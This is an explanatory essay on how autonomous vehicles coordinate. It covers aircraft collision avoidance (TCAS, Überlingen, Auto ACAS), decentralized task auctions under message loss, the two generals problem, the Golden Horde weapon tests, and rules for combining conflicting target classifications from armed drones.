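Each robot can estimate the other's opinion from how it moves, so the two don't have to exchange opinions by radio. Qi and colleagues report that in three case studies their strategy coordinated with every randomly encountered partner that was willing to carry out one of the acceptable outcomes. The theory covers only two machines, which must already agree on the acceptable outcomes and need some time for their opinions to separate. The fixed rule is probably better for airliners with unique addresses and 35 seconds to spare, because everyone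 can predict its result. The opinion method looks more useful for machines that share no such rule.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

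The computers had resolved the conflict correctly by giving the two aircraft opposite instructions. But the Tupolev's crew then had incompatible orders from its computer and the controller, and the two crews gave priority to different sources. If both crews had given priority to the same source, whichever it was, they would probably have avoided the collision, because the controller had told only one aircraft to descend. German investigators concluded that the regulations and manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

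Under the FAA's current guide, a crew must follow an advisory that contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the flight or the crew can see the other aircraft and are sure of avoiding it. Once a crew reports that it is responding to an advisory, the controller must not issue instructions that contradict it. The controller is also no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft the standard distance from others until it has returned to its assigned altitude or met one of two similar conditions. Warnings about terrain and wind shear take priority over TCAS and silence its spoken alerts.

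The accident also exposed a weakness in the software. The version of TCAS then in use did not reliably reverse its advisories when two aircraft were close in altitude and moving in the same vertical direction. The FAA calls this situation a "vertical chase", and it can arise when one pilot follows the advisory and the other does not. A 2001 near miss in Japan, in which a pilot also flew opposite to the advisory, had shown the same problem.

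Part of the difficulty was that TCAS calculated its advisories as if its own crew would comply. The revised standard reproduced by CAAB requires the system to compare the aircraft's actual vertical speed with the advisory and, if the crew is not following it, to base its calculations on the aircraft's actual motion. In a case like Überlingen, this makes it more likely that the systems will adjust to the descent of the aircraft whose crew is not complying and instruct the other to climb. The requirement applied to new installations from 2014 and to all units from 2017.

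MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) evaluated this revision, version 7.1, which corrected two potential safety problems. The second was the wording of an alert. Some pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" had increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it, so the designers changed the alert to "Level off, level off". Even when two aircraft's computers agree on what each should do, coordination can still fail if one of them gives its pilot an unclear instruction.

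Despite these flaws, the case for TCAS is strong. Safety studies summarised by the FAA found that the total number of critical near mid-air collisions with TCAS, including those it causes, is less than a tenth of what it would be without it.

### Fighters that take their own escape

TCAS would be little use to fighters in formation. They fly close together on purpose, so a system that warned of every aircraft less than 35 seconds away would warn them constantly. TCAS also leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot, who takes several seconds to respond and may disobey the instruction, as happened at Überlingen.

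The US Air Force Research Laboratory and Swedish partners, including the aircraft maker Saab, developed the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) to deal with both problems. Each fighter's computer continually works out an escape manoeuvre it could fly immediately. It calculates how much space the manoeuvre would need, allowing for wingspan and navigation error, and claims this space by sending it to the other aircraft over a data link. As long as the claimed spaces are far enough apart, each computer stores its escape manoeuvre. When the newest claims would come too close together, the computers take control and fly the stored manoeuvres.

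This lets the system wait until the last moment to act. A pilot in a dogfight may turn in any direction, so nobody can predict the aircraft's path well even a few seconds ahead. The escape is much easier to predict because a computer will fly it. When a collision is imminent, the aircraft already have a pair of escapes that were compatible a moment earlier, so they do not have to start negotiating. The data link is the weak point, because if messages stop, each computer's information about the other's escape soon goes out of date. Reaching agreement over unreliable links is a general problem, and it is harder when machines are dividing up tasks.

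The partners tested Auto ACAS on F-16s in 2003 by flying staged encounters, and reported that the automatic escapes worked. Staged encounters are limited evidence, though, because the aircraft run the same software and their pilots know what is about to happen.

The automatic system for preventing collisions between aircraft has been slower to reach operational squadrons than a related system that stops fighters from flying into the ground. The US Air Force began fielding the ground-avoidance system on F-16s in 2014 and later on F-35s. It also performs an automatic, last-moment escape, but it does not have to coordinate with another aircraft.

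### Why this is hard to copy

Avoiding a mid-air collision is an unusually favourable case for automatic coordination, because both parties want the same outcome and giving way causes little disruption. An advisory typically moves an airliner 300 to 500 feet from its assigned altitude, so an airline has no reason to want a lower address. When drones are dividing up tasks, it matters more which of them gives way.

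TCAS also mostly handles encounters between two aircraft. When several aircraft are a threat at once, it looks for one instruction, or a combination such as "do not climb" and "do not descend", that keeps its own aircraft clear of all of them. The FAA acknowledges that this may not achieve the full margin from each. A swarm of hundreds of drones could produce many overlapping encounters in which every manoeuvre to avoid one drone creates a conflict with another.

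Automatic collision avoidance depends above all on every aircraft carrying compatible equipment. TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and military aircraft may switch theirs off to avoid being located. Regulators take great care to keep new systems compatible with old ones. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, a change to the standards of the UN's aviation agency, allowed a newer system called ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS on the basis that the two remain fully interoperable. In simulations that ICAO cited, ACAS X cut the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 per cent, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. Its designers could improve how each aircraft chooses its manoeuvre because they kept the method by which the two aircraft agree, and competing drone makers have no such common method.

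### Making way for a priority aircraft

TCAS treats the two aircraft as equals, which is wrong if one has lost its engine and cannot climb. *Plan-and-Avoid* (Tekaslan, Atkins and Neogi, 2026) proposes a system for cases where one aircraft must keep to its path, because of an emergency or an urgent mission, and the others have to make way.

One example is a light aircraft gliding to a forced landing. An onboard planner first looks for a route to a landing site, avoiding other traffic where possible. The aircraft sends the route to a separate computer, which compares it with the planned routes of nearby aircraft. Two aircraft conflict if they will be too close horizontally and vertically at the same time. To allow for uncertain positions, the computer adds each aircraft's maximum expected error to the required distance. If the two aircraft have probabilities p and p′ of exceeding their maximum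 expected horizontal errors, and the computer judges them far enough apart horizontally, the chance that they are actually too close horizontally is at most p + p′.

The computer tells any aircraft still on the ground to delay take-off. For aircraft in the air it looks for the least disruptive change that works, in this order:

- fly faster or slower on the same route
- fly higher or lower
- take a longer path and then rejoin the route
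- divert to a holding point.

It rejects any change that would increase the risk to other traffic. This check matters in encounters like the one between the three boats.

Tekaslan and colleagues tested the system in simulation with recorded air traffic from around Washington, D.C. They ran more than 900 forced landings, equivalent to over 140 hours of gliding. Route planning alone avoided all other traffic in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 50.4 per cent for a simpler geometric method. That left 575 encounters in which another aircraft had to move, and the system found a workable instruction for every one. The most common instructions were to change speed (36 per cent), delay take-off (27 per cent) and divert (18 per cent). The whole process took at most 5.7 seconds on a personal computer, including one second for messages in both directions.

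Of the 418 instructions to aircraft already flying, 93.5 per cent came at least 35 seconds before the predicted problem, which is the alert threshold in an existing standard for uncrewed aircraft. This percentage excludes delayed take-offs. The other 27 instructions gave less notice, the shortest being 7.7 seconds. A human pilot might well need most of that time just to understand the message. The paper attributes the short notice to emergencies that began when another aircraft was already close.

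Finding a workable instruction for all 575 encounters also doesn't mean that the method prevented 575 collisions, because the required separation is much larger than the distance that counts as a near miss. The simulations assumed that the other aircraft had shared their routes and would obey instructions. Tekaslan and colleagues say that the method does not support uncooperative traffic, and that aircraft would still need a system like TCAS in case one departed from the plan. Jamming would be a particular problem for military use, because the emergency route and the resulting instructions both travel by data link.

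The system also relies on having only one priority aircraft at a time. The paper leaves simultaneous emergencies to future work. If two aircraft both claimed priority, comparing their addresses would decide between them, but without regard to which could safely wait.

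## Dividing tasks among vehicles: auctions and the Golden Horde tests

Comparing addresses is good enough for two airliners, but if several drones had to divide a list of places to survey, the same rule would often send the wrong one. Another drone might be closer, have more fuel or carry a better camera.

One remedy is to have a single computer collect each vehicle's position, work out the best division of tasks and send out the orders. The whole group then depends on that computer and on the radio links to it. Engineers have therefore developed methods, many of them resembling auctions, that let vehicles divide the work among themselves.

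### An auction without an auctioneer

Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA) in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. The algorithm remains a cornerstone of the field, according to *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026).

Each vehicle keeps an ordered list of the tasks it has claimed, called its bundle. It also keeps a table of the highest bid it knows of for each task and which vehicle made that bid. The vehicles alternate between two phases.

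In the first phase, each vehicle fills its bundle. For every task it has not yet claimed, it works out how much its total score would rise if it fitted the task into its route at the best point. That increase is its bid:

bid = (score of the route with the task) − (score of the route without it).

A vehicle that will already be passing a bridge can therefore bid more to photograph it than one that would have to make a special trip. Each vehicle ignores a task if it cannot beat the bid listed in its table, then claims the most valuable of the remaining tasks. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it can win no more tasks.

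In the second phase, each vehicle sends its table to the vehicles within radio range and updates its own from theirs. It keeps the highest bid for each task and passes that bid on, even if the bidder is out of its own radio range, so a high bid can spread from neighbour to neighbour through the whole group. A fixed rule breaks ties.

A vehicle drops any task on which another vehicle has outbid it. It also drops every task it claimed after that one, because it calculated those later bids as if it would also be doing the lost task. If it bid high for the bridge only because its plan already took it to the next village, that bid is too high once it loses the village. The vehicles then return to the first phase and continue until their tables stop changing.

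### Two drones and two areas

Suppose drones A and B have two areas to survey and enough fuel for one area each. They value the areas as follows:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 10 | 8 |
| Drone B | 9 | 3 |

Both drones start by bidding for the north, A with 10 and B with 9. After they exchange tables, B drops the north because A's bid is higher, and bids 3 for the south. A does not contest the south because its bundle is full. The result is worth 10 + 3 = 13. Swapping the areas would have made it worth 8 + 9 = 17.

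The auction misses the better division because a bid contains no information about the bidder's alternatives. A would lose only 2 by taking the south instead of the north, whereas B loses 6.

Choi and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the vehicles always settle on a division in which no two of them have the same task, and that this division is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. When each vehicle gets only one task, the one-half follows from the fact that the auction in effect awards the highest remaining bid first. An award worth v can rule out at most two pairings of vehicle and task from the best division, one that needed the same vehicle and one that needed the same task. Neither can be worth more than v, or the auction would have awarded it first. So the best division is worth at most twice as much as the auction's.

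The drones got 13 out of a possible 17, or 76 per cent, but the auction can do much worse. If A had valued the areas at 10 and 9.9, and B had valued them at 9.9 and 0, the auction would have produced 10 out of a possible 19.8.

### What the guarantees require

The scoring has to follow a rule of diminishing returns, so that taking on one task never makes another more valuable to the same vehicle. Some real tasks break this rule. Two photographs of a building from different angles may be worth far more together than separately, so a drone that has claimed one will bid high for the other. If it then loses the first, its high bid for the second is no longer justified, but may already have driven other bidders away. The vehicles can keep correcting such bids without reaching agreement. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) applies the algorithm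 to satellites using scores that do not strictly satisfy the rule, but adjusts the bids so that the satellites still reach agreement.

Bids also have to reach every vehicle. If the radio network stays connected and the vehicles exchange tables in synchronized rounds, the number of rounds needed is at most the number of tasks awarded times the number of radio hops between the two most distant vehicles. Ten tasks and three hops would need at most 30 rounds. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus* notes that the volume of messages may become a bottleneck in a large group.

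The vehicles don't need identical maps, because they compare bids rather than the information behind them. Choi and colleagues showed that vehicles with inconsistent information about the situation can still divide the tasks without duplication. If one vehicle's map is wrong, its bids will be wrong too, and the group may agree on a poor division. An auction also can't establish which of two drones has identified an object correctly.

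The bids must also use the same scale, which is easy when one team writes all the software. If two manufacturers use different scoring, the vehicles that score more generously will win too many tasks, whether or not anyone intended it.

### When one message goes missing

Suppose A's bid of 10 does not reach B, but B's bid of 9 reaches A. A flies north because its bid is higher, and B also flies north because it has received no higher bid. No vehicle surveys the south, and the group gets 10 instead of 13.

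If B had waited, another message from A would probably have corrected the mistake. But B has to leave eventually, so the algorithm needs a rule for when to stop waiting for messages. According to *Distributed Observation Scheduling*, the original version stops after a set number of rounds without new messages, while the satellite version stops after one such round or when it reaches a limit on rounds.

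Stopping early saves time, but silence may mean either that everyone agrees or that messages are not getting through. If A transmits in every round and half the messages are lost at random, B has a one-in-two chance of hearing nothing in any given round, and a one-in-32 chance of hearing nothing for five rounds in a row. Waiting longer makes a mistake less likely but cannot rule it out.

### The two generals

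Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two generals are on opposite sides of an enemy army. They need to attack together or not at all, and can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes a time, but will not attack without knowing that the second received the message. The second sends a confirmation, but does not know whether it arrived. A confirmation of the confirmation could also be lost, so its sender would have the same doubt.

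No finite number of messages is enough. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) outlines the proof, which also applies to the two drones. Suppose A is set to survey the north and B the south, but swapping would raise the total from 13 to 17. Each should switch only if the other does.

If some exchange of messages could guarantee that drones A and B would agree, there would be a shortest such exchange. Its last message goes, say, from A to B. A cannot tell whether that message arrived, so A must do the same thing in either case. Because the exchange guarantees agreement, B must also do the same thing in either case. The drones could therefore have left the last message out and still agreed, which contradicts the assumption that this exchange was the shortest. The same reasoning applies to every earlier message, so the drones are left with whatever they had decided before they lost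 touch.

So the drones can be certain of agreeing only if the outcome does not depend on the messages. Because the generals start with no plan to attack, any procedure that never lets one attack alone also ensures that neither ever attacks, as *Common knowledge revisited* shows.

Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, traced the difficulty to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. They proved that whenever the generals attack under a correct procedure, the attack must be common knowledge. Each confirmation adds only one more level, but the generals need infinitely many. Two officers talking face to face gain common knowledge at once because each can see the other listening.

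Better radios would not remove the problem unless they were perfect. *Back to the Coordinated Attack Problem* (2021) notes that agreement remains impossible even if the enemy can block any particular message but cannot block all of them forever. Delay has a similar effect. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates a theorem by Halpern and Moses that a message's arrival can never become common knowledge if there is no limit on how long messages may take.

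### Choosing the fallback before departure

The theorem rules out certainty, but the drones may not need it. A could announce several times that it is going south, then go whether or not it gets a reply. B would go north if it received any of the announcements, and would otherwise follow the original plan and survey the south.

If f is the chance that B receives none of the announcements, the drones end up in the same area with probability f. The south is then worth 8, from A's better survey, and the north is worth nothing. The average result is

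17(1 − f) + 8f = 17 − 9f,

which is better than the safe 13 whenever f is below 4/9. With half of all messages lost at random, a single announcement gives an average of 12.5, which is slightly worse than not trying to swap. Two announcements give 14.75 and five give about 16.7. Jamming is less forgiving than random loss, since it may block all five announcements together.

The gamble is probably worthwhile for a survey, where the worst outcome is a wasted flight. Two boats approaching a narrow channel would do better to keep to a fixed order, because a misunderstanding could cause a collision.

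Either way, somebody has to set each vehicle's fallback behaviour before departure, because vehicles that have lost contact can't negotiate one. The fallbacks must be compatible with each other, and each must also be safe alongside anything the other drone might do after an apparent agreement, because one drone may believe that they have agreed to swap while the other follows its fallback. In the example, B's fallback of surveying the south puts both drones in the same airspace if the announcements get lost. If B stayed where it was until it heard from A, the result would still be worth 8 and the drones would be apart, but B would do nothing if jamming lasted the whole mission.

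### Recent tests with unreliable messages

How much lost messages matter depends heavily on the method used to divide tasks. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six methods in simulation, with four robots that had to visit ten targets on a grid. In one experiment, the robots stayed still and had up to 500 rounds of messages to divide the targets among themselves. A division was complete if every target appeared exactly once in the robots' routes, and stable if it then stayed the same through repeated checks. The table shows how many of 100 attempts produced a complete division and how many produced a stable one. It leaves out the sixth method, which plans only one target at a time.

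| Method | How the robots decide | No messages lost (complete / stable) | Half of messages lost (complete / stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous CBBA | Bid on bundles of tasks | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| Performance Impact | Claim tasks according to the travel each adds | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| Decentralised genetic algorithm | Improve and exchange plans for the whole team | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |
| Hybrid information and plan consensus | Predict each other's plans, then compare | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
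| Clone-based Hungarian matching | Each calculate the whole division | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

In asynchronous CBBA, the vehicles do not have to synchronize their messages. They timestamp each record so that a delayed message does not replace newer information.

The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look because all the robots began with the same complete list of targets and starting positions. With Hungarian matching, each robot used this list to calculate the best assignment for everyone and then carried out its own part. The robots sent no messages about the division in this experiment, so losing messages could not affect it.

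The approach can fail when the vehicles have different information. In the survey example, if both drones had all four values, they would both calculate that swapping is best. But if A wrongly believed that B valued the north at 4, A would calculate 13 for the original plan and 12 for the swap, and fly north. B, with the correct values, would also fly north, and neither would have any sign that something was wrong.

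Lott and Honary also simulated full missions, in which the robots moved, divided the targets repeatedly and received incomplete reports of each other's positions. The differences were smaller in these simulations. Averaged over 24 conditions with poor communication, the busiest robot travelled about 10 per cent further with asynchronous CBBA than with the best method. The team's total travel was 43 per cent greater than with the method that gave the lowest total.

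A bad initial division did less damage here because a robot kept a target on its list until it visited the target itself or received a report of another robot there. Lost messages therefore led to duplicated visits rather than missed targets. With the settings meant to minimise total travel, the methods averaged between 1.15 and 3.41 duplicated visits per mission. Keeping targets on the list is a sensible fallback if the robots have fuel to spare, but drones A and B, with enough fuel for one area each, could not have used it.

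In the simulation, each robot announced the square it was about to enter, and these announcements always arrived, however many other messages were lost. The study therefore measured disputes over tasks without the disputes over space that jamming would probably also cause.

Even bundle length should depend on the quality of the radio link. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) ran 300 ten-target missions with each combination of settings. With perfect communication, letting each robot claim up to twelve tasks instead of one reduced total travel under asynchronous CBBA by 19 per cent, but it also concentrated the work on fewer robots, so the busiest one travelled 45.6 per cent further.

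When the simulation dropped a quarter of the messages, total travel rose by 19.7 per cent for robots that claimed one task at a time and by 64.7 per cent for those that could claim twelve. The limit that minimised total travel fell from twelve tasks to two. With a limit of twelve, total travel was 14.4 per cent higher than with a limit of two, and the busiest robot travelled 30 per cent further. Lott and Honary suggest that robots that have claimed many tasks are left with more outdated claims when messages are lost.

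If the vehicles use this kind of auction, an operator who expects jamming should therefore probably set short bundles before they leave. This advice does not apply to every method, because shorter bundles did not help the one that predicts other robots' plans. The exact figures will not carry over to real operations, because the study simulated identical robots and dropped each message independently of the others.

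### Golden Horde

The US Air Force tested a much more restricted form of coordination in a programme called Golden Horde. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) fitted small guided bombs with radios and software that let them share information and adjust their actions together after release. People had no opportunity to settle disputes among the weapons during the few minutes of flight, and a mistake could have been far more serious than a duplicated survey.

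The weapons coordinated through what AFRL calls plays, named after the rehearsed moves in American football. A play is an established group behaviour that the weapons can switch on or off when predefined conditions are met. A mission planner loaded rules of engagement into the weapons before the flight. AFRL describes the weapons as semi-autonomous because they could carry out only approved plays and had to stay within those rules.

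AFRL (2021) dates the first test to 15 December 2020, though *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021) gives 13 December. An F-16 released two of the weapons, which established contact with each other, applied their rules of engagement and selected a joint course of action. But an incorrect software load kept the commands for that action from reaching the weapons' navigation systems, and both weapons went to a fail-safe location instead.

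AFRL called the demonstration successful. Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, called it only a partial success, which seems fairer. The weapons reached agreement by radio, which the two generals problem makes difficult, but a fault inside each weapon then kept them from acting on it. The drone boats off California may have had a similar fault.

The fallback worked. The team must have chosen the fail-safe location before the flight, since no updated location reached the navigation systems. The fallback also did not depend on the radio link or the collaboration software, so the fault that stopped the agreed plan did not affect it. A location where nobody can get hurt is easy to find on a test range but may be much harder to find elsewhere. A location that is safe when planners choose it may also not be safe by the time a weapon arrives.

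AFRL corrected the software and checked it in simulations that included the real hardware. In the second test, on 19 February 2021, four weapons communicated, divided their tasks within the preset rules and coordinated their timing. According to AFRL (2021), the last test, on 25 May, connected six weapons and a ground station. The station sent the weapons a new instruction during the flight, and they acted on it.

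That instruction let people outside the group still redirect it, but it also created another way for the weapons' plans to conflict. If a new instruction reaches only four of six weapons, the other two will continue with the old one unless their neighbours pass on the new one. AFRL reported no test of this. All three flights show that the weapons could coordinate when their radios worked, but they give little evidence of what would happen without radio contact.

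### Why the programme moved to simulation

AFRL had planned further flights, first with a collaborative version of an air-launched decoy and then with decoys and bombs together. It cancelled them and moved to a simulation environment called the Colosseum, in which real weapons would have virtual copies. AFRL said this would let it test, improve and pass on the technology more quickly.

This did not necessarily mean that the flights had gone badly. AFRL had said after the first test that it did not intend to put the technology into service on that particular bomb, which was a test platform. There is also a good technical reason to use simulation, since only simulation can cover enough combinations of lost messages, faults and starting positions to find the rare ones in which coordination fails. The three flights involved twelve weapons in total, whereas Lott and Honary's main experiment consisted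 of 112,500 simulated missions.

The fault in the first test came from how the software was loaded onto a real weapon, so a purely virtual copy with the correct software would have worked. AFRL's plan for the Colosseum also included tests with real hardware and with drones standing in for weapons, which could catch such faults.

### Preset plays or open auctions

The main advantage of plays is that people can examine them beforehand. A commander can read a list of five plays, reject one and understand roughly what the other four will do. An auction has too many possible outcomes to review this way. Ten tasks can be divided among four vehicles in more than a million ways, not counting the order in which each vehicle does them.

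Auctions can also react sharply to small changes. If a slightly different sensor reading lowered A's estimate of the north's value from 10 to 8.9, B would win the north with its bid of 9 and A would go south. In this case the swap would raise the total from 13 to 17, but a person watching the drones would find it hard to predict or explain.

Poor communication makes plays less predictable than they seem. If four vehicles always use the same one of five plays, testers have five situations to check. That number rises to 5<sup>4</sup>, or 625, if lost messages can leave the vehicles using different plays. The two generals problem applies to switching plays as well as to swapping survey areas. Designers can reduce the risk by choosing plays that remain safe when only some vehicles switch, but they have to check that the plays are safe in those cases.

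Plays also cover only the situations their designers expected. When no play fits, the vehicles have to follow their fallback behaviour. An auction can handle an unplanned task or the loss of a vehicle, as long as the scoring still makes sense.

Planners could combine the two approaches, using plays and rules of engagement to limit which actions the vehicles may take and an auction to assign each permitted task. The limits could be loose for unarmed survey drones, because the worst result is usually duplicated work. For weapons, it seems better to accept a less efficient division of tasks so that the vehicles use only behaviours that somebody has read, tested and approved.

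## Two armed drones that disagree about a target

Auctions and plays divide up work, but they don't help when two drones classify the same vehicle differently. CNAS opens its report on interoperability with a fictional example, set in 2035 during a war in eastern Europe. A surveillance drone at 5,000 metres detects what appears to be a tank among trees. A nearby commander sends two loitering munitions (drones that can circle an area before diving onto a target) to assess the vehicle and disable it. The two munitions come from different manufacturers because nothing else was available.

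As they approach, munition A classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank. Munition B, also with high confidence, classifies it as a friendly personnel carrier, probably passing through on another operation. Jamming prevents both from contacting an operator, their batteries are running low, and the vehicle is about to move. A and B may still be able to message each other, but exchanging classifications does not settle which is correct.

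The report suggests three rules the munitions might follow, without choosing between them. They could rely on the scout, call off the attack if there is any doubt, or each act on its own logic. A programmer could also have the drones follow the majority, or combine all their reports into one probability. Combining the reports is the most demanding method, but its arithmetic makes it easier to see where the simpler rules go wrong.

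### Combining the reports

Suppose that, before any drone reports, the vehicle is equally likely to be an enemy or a friend. Suppose also that each drone classifies vehicles correctly 95 per cent of the time, whichever kind they are. A report of an enemy is then 19 times as likely if the vehicle really is an enemy (0.95) as if it is a friend (0.05). Under Bayes' rule, each independent report of an enemy multiplies the odds by 19, and each report of a friend divides them by 19. The scout and A report an enemy and B reports a friend, so

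odds of an enemy = 1 × 19 × 19 ÷ 19 = 19.

Odds of 19 to 1 are a probability of 95 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the drones err independently, so that a mistake by the scout does not make the same mistake by A more likely. If the scout and A run the same model and always fail together, their two reports count as one. B's report cancels it, and the probability falls to 50 per cent.

Whether 95 per cent is enough depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. Suppose the commander judges that striking a friend is 99 times worse than sparing an enemy. If p is the probability that the vehicle is an enemy, the average harm is 99(1 − p) from attacking and p from holding fire. Attacking is better only if p is above 0.99, so the munitions should hold fire in both cases.

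| Reports | Odds of an enemy | Probability | Above 99 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two enemy, one friend, independent errors | 19 to 1 | 95% | No |
| Two enemy from one shared model, one friend | 1 to 1 | 50% | No |
| Three enemy, all from one shared model | 19 to 1 | 95% | No |
| Two enemy, independent errors | 361 to 1 | 99.7% | Yes |
| Three enemy, independent errors | 6,859 to 1 | 99.99% | Yes |

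Two drones with independent errors that both report a tank raise the probability above the threshold, but it stays at 95 per cent if the drones run copies of one model, even if three drones report one.

The starting odds also matter. If nine in ten vehicles in that area were the enemy's, the same split among three independent reports would give odds of 171 to 1, or 99.4 per cent, and the munitions would attack. With the shared model, the figure would be 90 per cent. Knowing where friendly units are can therefore matter as much as having a better camera. In the CNAS scenario, the carrier may be there because of another unit's operation, and jamming would keep the munitions from receiving any late news of it.

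### Errors that drones share

Drones from different makers can make the same errors even when their software differs, because the makers may have started from the same base model or trained their models on the same photographs. A munition may also use the scout's label as a starting point, in which case its agreement with the scout is only partly independent.

Even a little copying does a lot of damage. Suppose A repeats the scout's classification some fraction c of the time and otherwise makes its own, independent one. Two reports of an enemy then multiply the odds by

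19 × (0.95 + 0.05c) / (0.05 + 0.95c).

This is 361 when c = 0 and 19 when c = 1. When c = 0.5 it is only about 35, much closer to the value for a straight copy. Once c exceeds about 0.14, or one time in seven, two matching reports no longer reach the 99 per cent threshold, even if no other report disagrees.

The value of c is hard to measure. Testing A alone shows how often it is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the same vehicles as the scout. To find that out, testers have to show both systems the same vehicles and compare their mistakes, which requires rival manufacturers to submit their products to a joint test.

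Some measures that make machines more compatible may also make their errors more alike. CNAS recommends that programmes share modelling and simulation tools, because engineers who develop against the same simulation tend to produce systems that work together. But if the simulation represents friendly carriers inaccurately, every system trained on it may learn the same mistake. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders defence and intelligence agencies to start exchanging AI models and data for shared applications. It also calls for diverse suppliers, but if two suppliers use the same exchanged models and data, their systems may still provide little independent evidence about a target. Sharing makes sense particularly for rules about who gives way, where identical behaviour is useful. It seems better to deliberately keep some of the models and training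 data used to identify targets separate.

### What a stated confidence is worth

The arithmetic so far has used each drone's actual error rate, but software in the field would more likely use the confidence figure that each classifier attaches to its report. Those figures need scrutiny, because in the scenario both drones report high confidence and at least one is wrong.

A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 95 per cent of the vehicles it labels with 95 per cent confidence are labelled correctly. A neural network typically produces its confidence figure by converting its internal scores for each category into numbers that add up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but the conversion does not ensure that they match the error rate. Training usually rewards the network for putting nearly all the weight on the correct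 label of each training image, which tends to push confidence up. If the only categories are tank, carrier and truck, the network will also divide 100 per cent among those three when the image shows something else, such as a haystack.

Overconfidence in one drone can change the decision. If A states 99.9 per cent confidence but is right only 95 per cent of the time, its report multiplies the odds by 999 instead of 19. Combined with the other two reports, that gives odds of 999 to 1, and the munitions attack on evidence that supports only 95 per cent confidence. A maker that calibrates its classifier carefully would also have less influence on the group than one that doesn't.

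Manufacturers can correct overconfidence by testing a classifier on labelled images and rescaling its stated confidence to match how often it is right. The correction holds for conditions like those in the test. For example, a classifier might state 95 per cent confidence for every vehicle, but be right 99 per cent of the time in the open and 59 per cent of the time among trees. If nine in ten test images show open ground, it is right 95 per cent of the time overall and looks well calibrated. For a vehicle among trees, as in the scenario, its report should multiply the odds by about 1.4 rather than 19.

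High confidence also takes a lot of testing to justify. To show with 95 per cent assurance that a classifier is right at least 95 per cent of the time, testers need 59 independent trials without an error. To show with the same assurance that it is right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, they need about 3,000. These trials should include images of partly hidden friendly vehicles, which are probably among the hardest to collect.

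Armed forces publish little about the calibration of their target classifiers. Learned models can get worse in unfamiliar conditions, so a classifier that was well calibrated at delivery may not stay so once an enemy changes its camouflage. Only monitoring in service would reveal this. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials for three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey did not measure calibration, but the result suggests that the Pentagon cannot count on noticing when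 a classifier's confidence stops being accurate.

### Trusting the best sensor

Given these difficulties, a programmer might prefer a rule that needs no probabilities. The simplest is to rely on the scout. One reason, given by CNAS, is that a surveillance aircraft probably has the best sensors and identification software. The scout's report also reached the commander before the munitions left, so the rule works even if A and B cannot communicate with anyone.

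But the scout looked earlier and from 5,000 metres. The munitions are closer, may have a better angle, and may be looking at a different vehicle by the time they arrive. The rule also discards evidence. Even if the scout were right 99 per cent of the time, a contradicting report from an independent drone that is right 95 per cent of the time would reduce the odds that the scout is right to 99 ÷ 19, or about 5 to 1, which is a probability of 84 per cent.

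### Taking a majority

If three drones make independent errors and each is right 95 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in only 0.7 per cent of encounters, compared with 5 per cent for a single drone. That seems to meet the commander's threshold.

The average is misleading because it includes the encounters in which the drones agree. They split two to one in about 14 per cent of encounters, and the majority is wrong in 5 per cent of those. A programmer who looked only at the average would approve a rule that doesn't meet the commander's standard when the drones disagree.

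Majority voting also gives extra weight to whichever model is most common. If three of the five drones in a group come from one manufacturer and run the same software, that software determines the result in every case.

### Letting any doubt stop the attack

Under a veto, one report of a friendly vehicle calls off the strike. The case for this rule is strong because a strike is irreversible, while a tank that escapes may be found again. The drones also don't need a common scale of confidence, and an overconfident classifier cannot outweigh a cautious one. In the CNAS scenario, the veto leads to the same decision as the full calculation, whether or not the scout and A share a model.

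Combining the drones' reports and letting any drone veto an attack can lead to different decisions in larger groups. If three of four independent reports identify the target as an enemy and one identifies it as friendly, the odds are 361 to 1 that it is an enemy. Combining the reports would lead to an attack that a veto would stop. Each extra drone also adds another chance of a mistaken veto. If each drone misidentifies an enemy tank as friendly 5 per cent of the time, at least one will make that mistake in 14 per cent of cases with three drones and 40 per cent with ten.

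An enemy can exploit a veto, because it can protect a tank by fooling only the weakest classifier in the group. Holding fire can also do harm. Enemy armour has been important to recent gains in the fictional war, so a tank that the munitions do not attack may kill friendly soldiers an hour later.

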